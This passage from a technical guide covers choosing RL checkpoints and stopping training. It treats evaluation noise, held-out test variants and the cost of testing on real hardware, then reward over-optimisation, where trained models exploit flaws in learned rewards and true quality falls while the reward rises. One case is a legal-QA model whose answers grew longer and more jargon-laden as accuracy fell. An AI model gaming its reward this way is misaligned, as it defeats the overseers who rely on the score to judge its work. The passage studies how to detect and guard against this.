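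Real dips also occur, and one scenario can dip while the average rises. In Chen and colleagues' study, programs written by Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting improved from 41% to 62% and then 81% average success over two rounds of revision. On one of the five tasks, packing syringes, success fell from 40% to 30% after the first round and then rose to 45%. Each figure is based on a few dozen test cases at most, so part of this dip may be due to chance. Stopping at the first fall in any scenario would still have meant missing most of the later improvement.

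Requiring several checks in a row reduces the risk of stopping during a dip, and saving every checkpoint lets the team return to an earlier one. The last checkpoint is not necessarily the most reliable, as Uesato and colleagues found with their simulated humanoid.

### The luck of the best checkpoint

The highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90%, and the team tests each with 100 rollouts. On average, the best will score about 95%.

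When checkpoints really do differ, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the size of the correction. They derived it for reward models, but it applies to any score that equals a true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, then

expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

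where V_true is the variance of the true values and V_noise the variance of the noise. If true success rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of two points, and the noise has a standard deviation of three, then a checkpoint that scored 97% has an expected true rate of 90 + 7 × 4/13, or about 92%. Choosing it is still sensible, since it is probably better than average. Reporting 97% would be a mistake.

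Fresh rollouts remove the bias from the reported figure, as Chang and colleagues showed for language models by splitting their test questions. Mills and colleagues guarded against the same bias across training runs by reporting results for all nine agents instead of the best one, on 40,412 circuits that were not used for training or stopping. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs for each method, so its figures probably overstate what a single run would achieve. The comparison between methods is less affected, provided each had the same number of runs.

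The bias returns if the team repeats the confirmation until a checkpoint passes. If each unacceptable checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 23%. The team should decide in advance how many candidates to confirm, and use a stricter test if it plans to confirm more than one.

### Training to the suite

Any scenario that influences training or selection gradually stops being an independent test. This is most obvious with evaluation stages, which send the agent back to the places where it failed. It happens more slowly when a team picks checkpoints with the same suite for months, because the team keeps design choices that happen to suit those scenarios. For example, the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues trained against known attacks handled those attacks well but lost to new variants.

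The usual remedy is to keep some variants of each scenario out of both training and checkpoint selection. For the blocked doorway, the team could use cardboard boxes for training and selection, and reserve a trolley, a ladder and a stack of chairs for the final test. Once a reserved variant has led to a change in training, the team needs to move it to the practice set and reserve a new one.

Mills and colleagues also tested their agent on circuits larger than any in its training data. It removed an average of 55.7% of two-qubit gates, compared with 57.7% on circuits of sizes it had trained on. It removed a smaller share on much larger circuits with 100 qubits. Tests like these show whether a skill carries over to the kinds of variation the testers thought to include. They can't cover a type of scenario missing from both the practice set and the reserve, so the ordinary trips in step 2 are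 still necessary.

### Cost on real hardware

Testing 20 checkpoints in 50 scenarios, with ten rollouts per checkpoint in each scenario, takes 10,000 rollouts. If each rollout lasts ten minutes, a single delivery robot would need almost 1,700 hours.

Simulation is cheaper but still costs money. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of about 27,600 simulated rollouts at $70,000, plus $36,500 for the language models that wrote the programs. In a three-hour timed run by Mills and colleagues, running the environment took about 80% of the time and updating the network only 9%. When the environment is this slow, frequent evaluation leaves less compute for training.

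The team can save most of the robot time by testing in stages. Offline measures or a simulator can narrow 20 checkpoints to three before testing on a real robot, which cuts the 1,700 hours to 250. The team can also stop testing a checkpoint once it can no longer pass. If the screening requires five successes in ten, six failures rule a checkpoint out, so checkpoint A would need only six rollouts of the rare scenario.

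The final confirmation is harder to shorten. A hundred rollouts in each of 50 scenarios would take more than 800 hours, so a team with one robot would have to reserve that many rollouts for the scenarios where failure is most serious. Some of those, such as a child running in front of a car, can't be staged with a real person, so the results depend on how realistic the simulator or dummy is.

### Rewards that are themselves wrong

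Stopping training or choosing checkpoints by reward assumes that a higher reward means a better outcome. Müller gives an example from Racetrack where it doesn't. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, discounted by 1% per step. One agent drives fast and close to the walls, arrives in 29 steps and earns 75.5. Another drives slowly down the middle, takes 37 steps and earns 69.6. The faster agent gets the higher reward on these trips, although it is much more likely to crash. If the penalty for crashing is made larger, the agent may instead learn to drive in circles or not to move.

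The problem grows when the reward is a learned model, because training favours outputs that the model overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this reward over-optimisation in the setting OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

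The gold score followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. For picking the best of n answers and for reinforcement learning respectively, the gold score was close to

R = d(α − βd)

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) in one case and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the other. A team could stop there if it knew α and β, but estimating them takes some gold scores. The learned reward alone gives no sign that training has passed the peak.

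Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. A KL divergence penalty, the common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It made the score settle sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Noise alone can't explain the fall, because under the formula for the luckiest checkpoint a higher score always implies a higher expected true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a rare output is responsible. A model produces three possible answers:

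| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary samples, but it gives its highest score to the rare answer 3, which is the worst of the three. If training maximises this reward with a KL penalty and the team gradually weakens the penalty, average quality first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the model shifts away from answer 2. Quality then falls towards 0.4 as optimisation makes answer 3, and with it the reward model's error, common.

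*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem with robotics reward models that judge success from video. One such model had hidden errors on a subset of cases, and optimisation then amplified those cases.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this rise and fall occurs outside language models. They generated many small worlds, each with a random true reward and a series of imperfect proxies for it. True reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of experiments.

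They explain this geometrically. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. Each reward function is a direction in the space of these lists, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what any policy can achieve. It then has to follow the edge, which may lower the true reward.

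This gives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. Suppose the team knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most 30 degrees. Any training step less than 60 degrees from the proxy is then less than 90 degrees from the true reward, so it raises both. Beyond 60 degrees, a step might lower the true reward, so training should stop. At that point, the proxy rises less than half as fast per unit of movement as it would if training could still move directly towards it.

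The rule's main weakness is its reliance on the 30-degree limit. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is 50 degrees, and a team that doesn't know the true reward may have little basis for choosing a limit. A cautious limit reduces performance, because training will often stop while the true reward is still rising. The rule also requires calculating how often a policy takes each action in each state, which is practical in a small grid world but much harder for a robot with a camera.

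Recent papers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. For example, a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all answers correctly and does no harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a given set of preference data allows training to move the model before performance levels off or gets worse.

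The worst case for early stopping would be an immediate decline, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) found a nearly immediate one in a language model trained on legal questions. The table shows three checkpoints from the first tenth of training.

| Training step (of 476) | Learned reward | True accuracy on 84 questions | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.0020 |
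| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.0073 |

A team that chose by learned reward would have picked the least accurate of the three. A limit on KL divergence would probably not have helped either, because the divergence was small. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

A scenario suite cannot correct this if the same reward model scores it, because the model's errors would also affect the floors. The team has to judge success by a measure that training does not optimise. If a camera-based model rewards the delivery robot whenever it detects a parcel on a desk, the suite could count a delivery only when the recipient scans the label. Such checks can be small if they happen early. In the legal example, 84 questions with known answers revealed a large fall in accuracy with nine-tenths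 of the training remaining.
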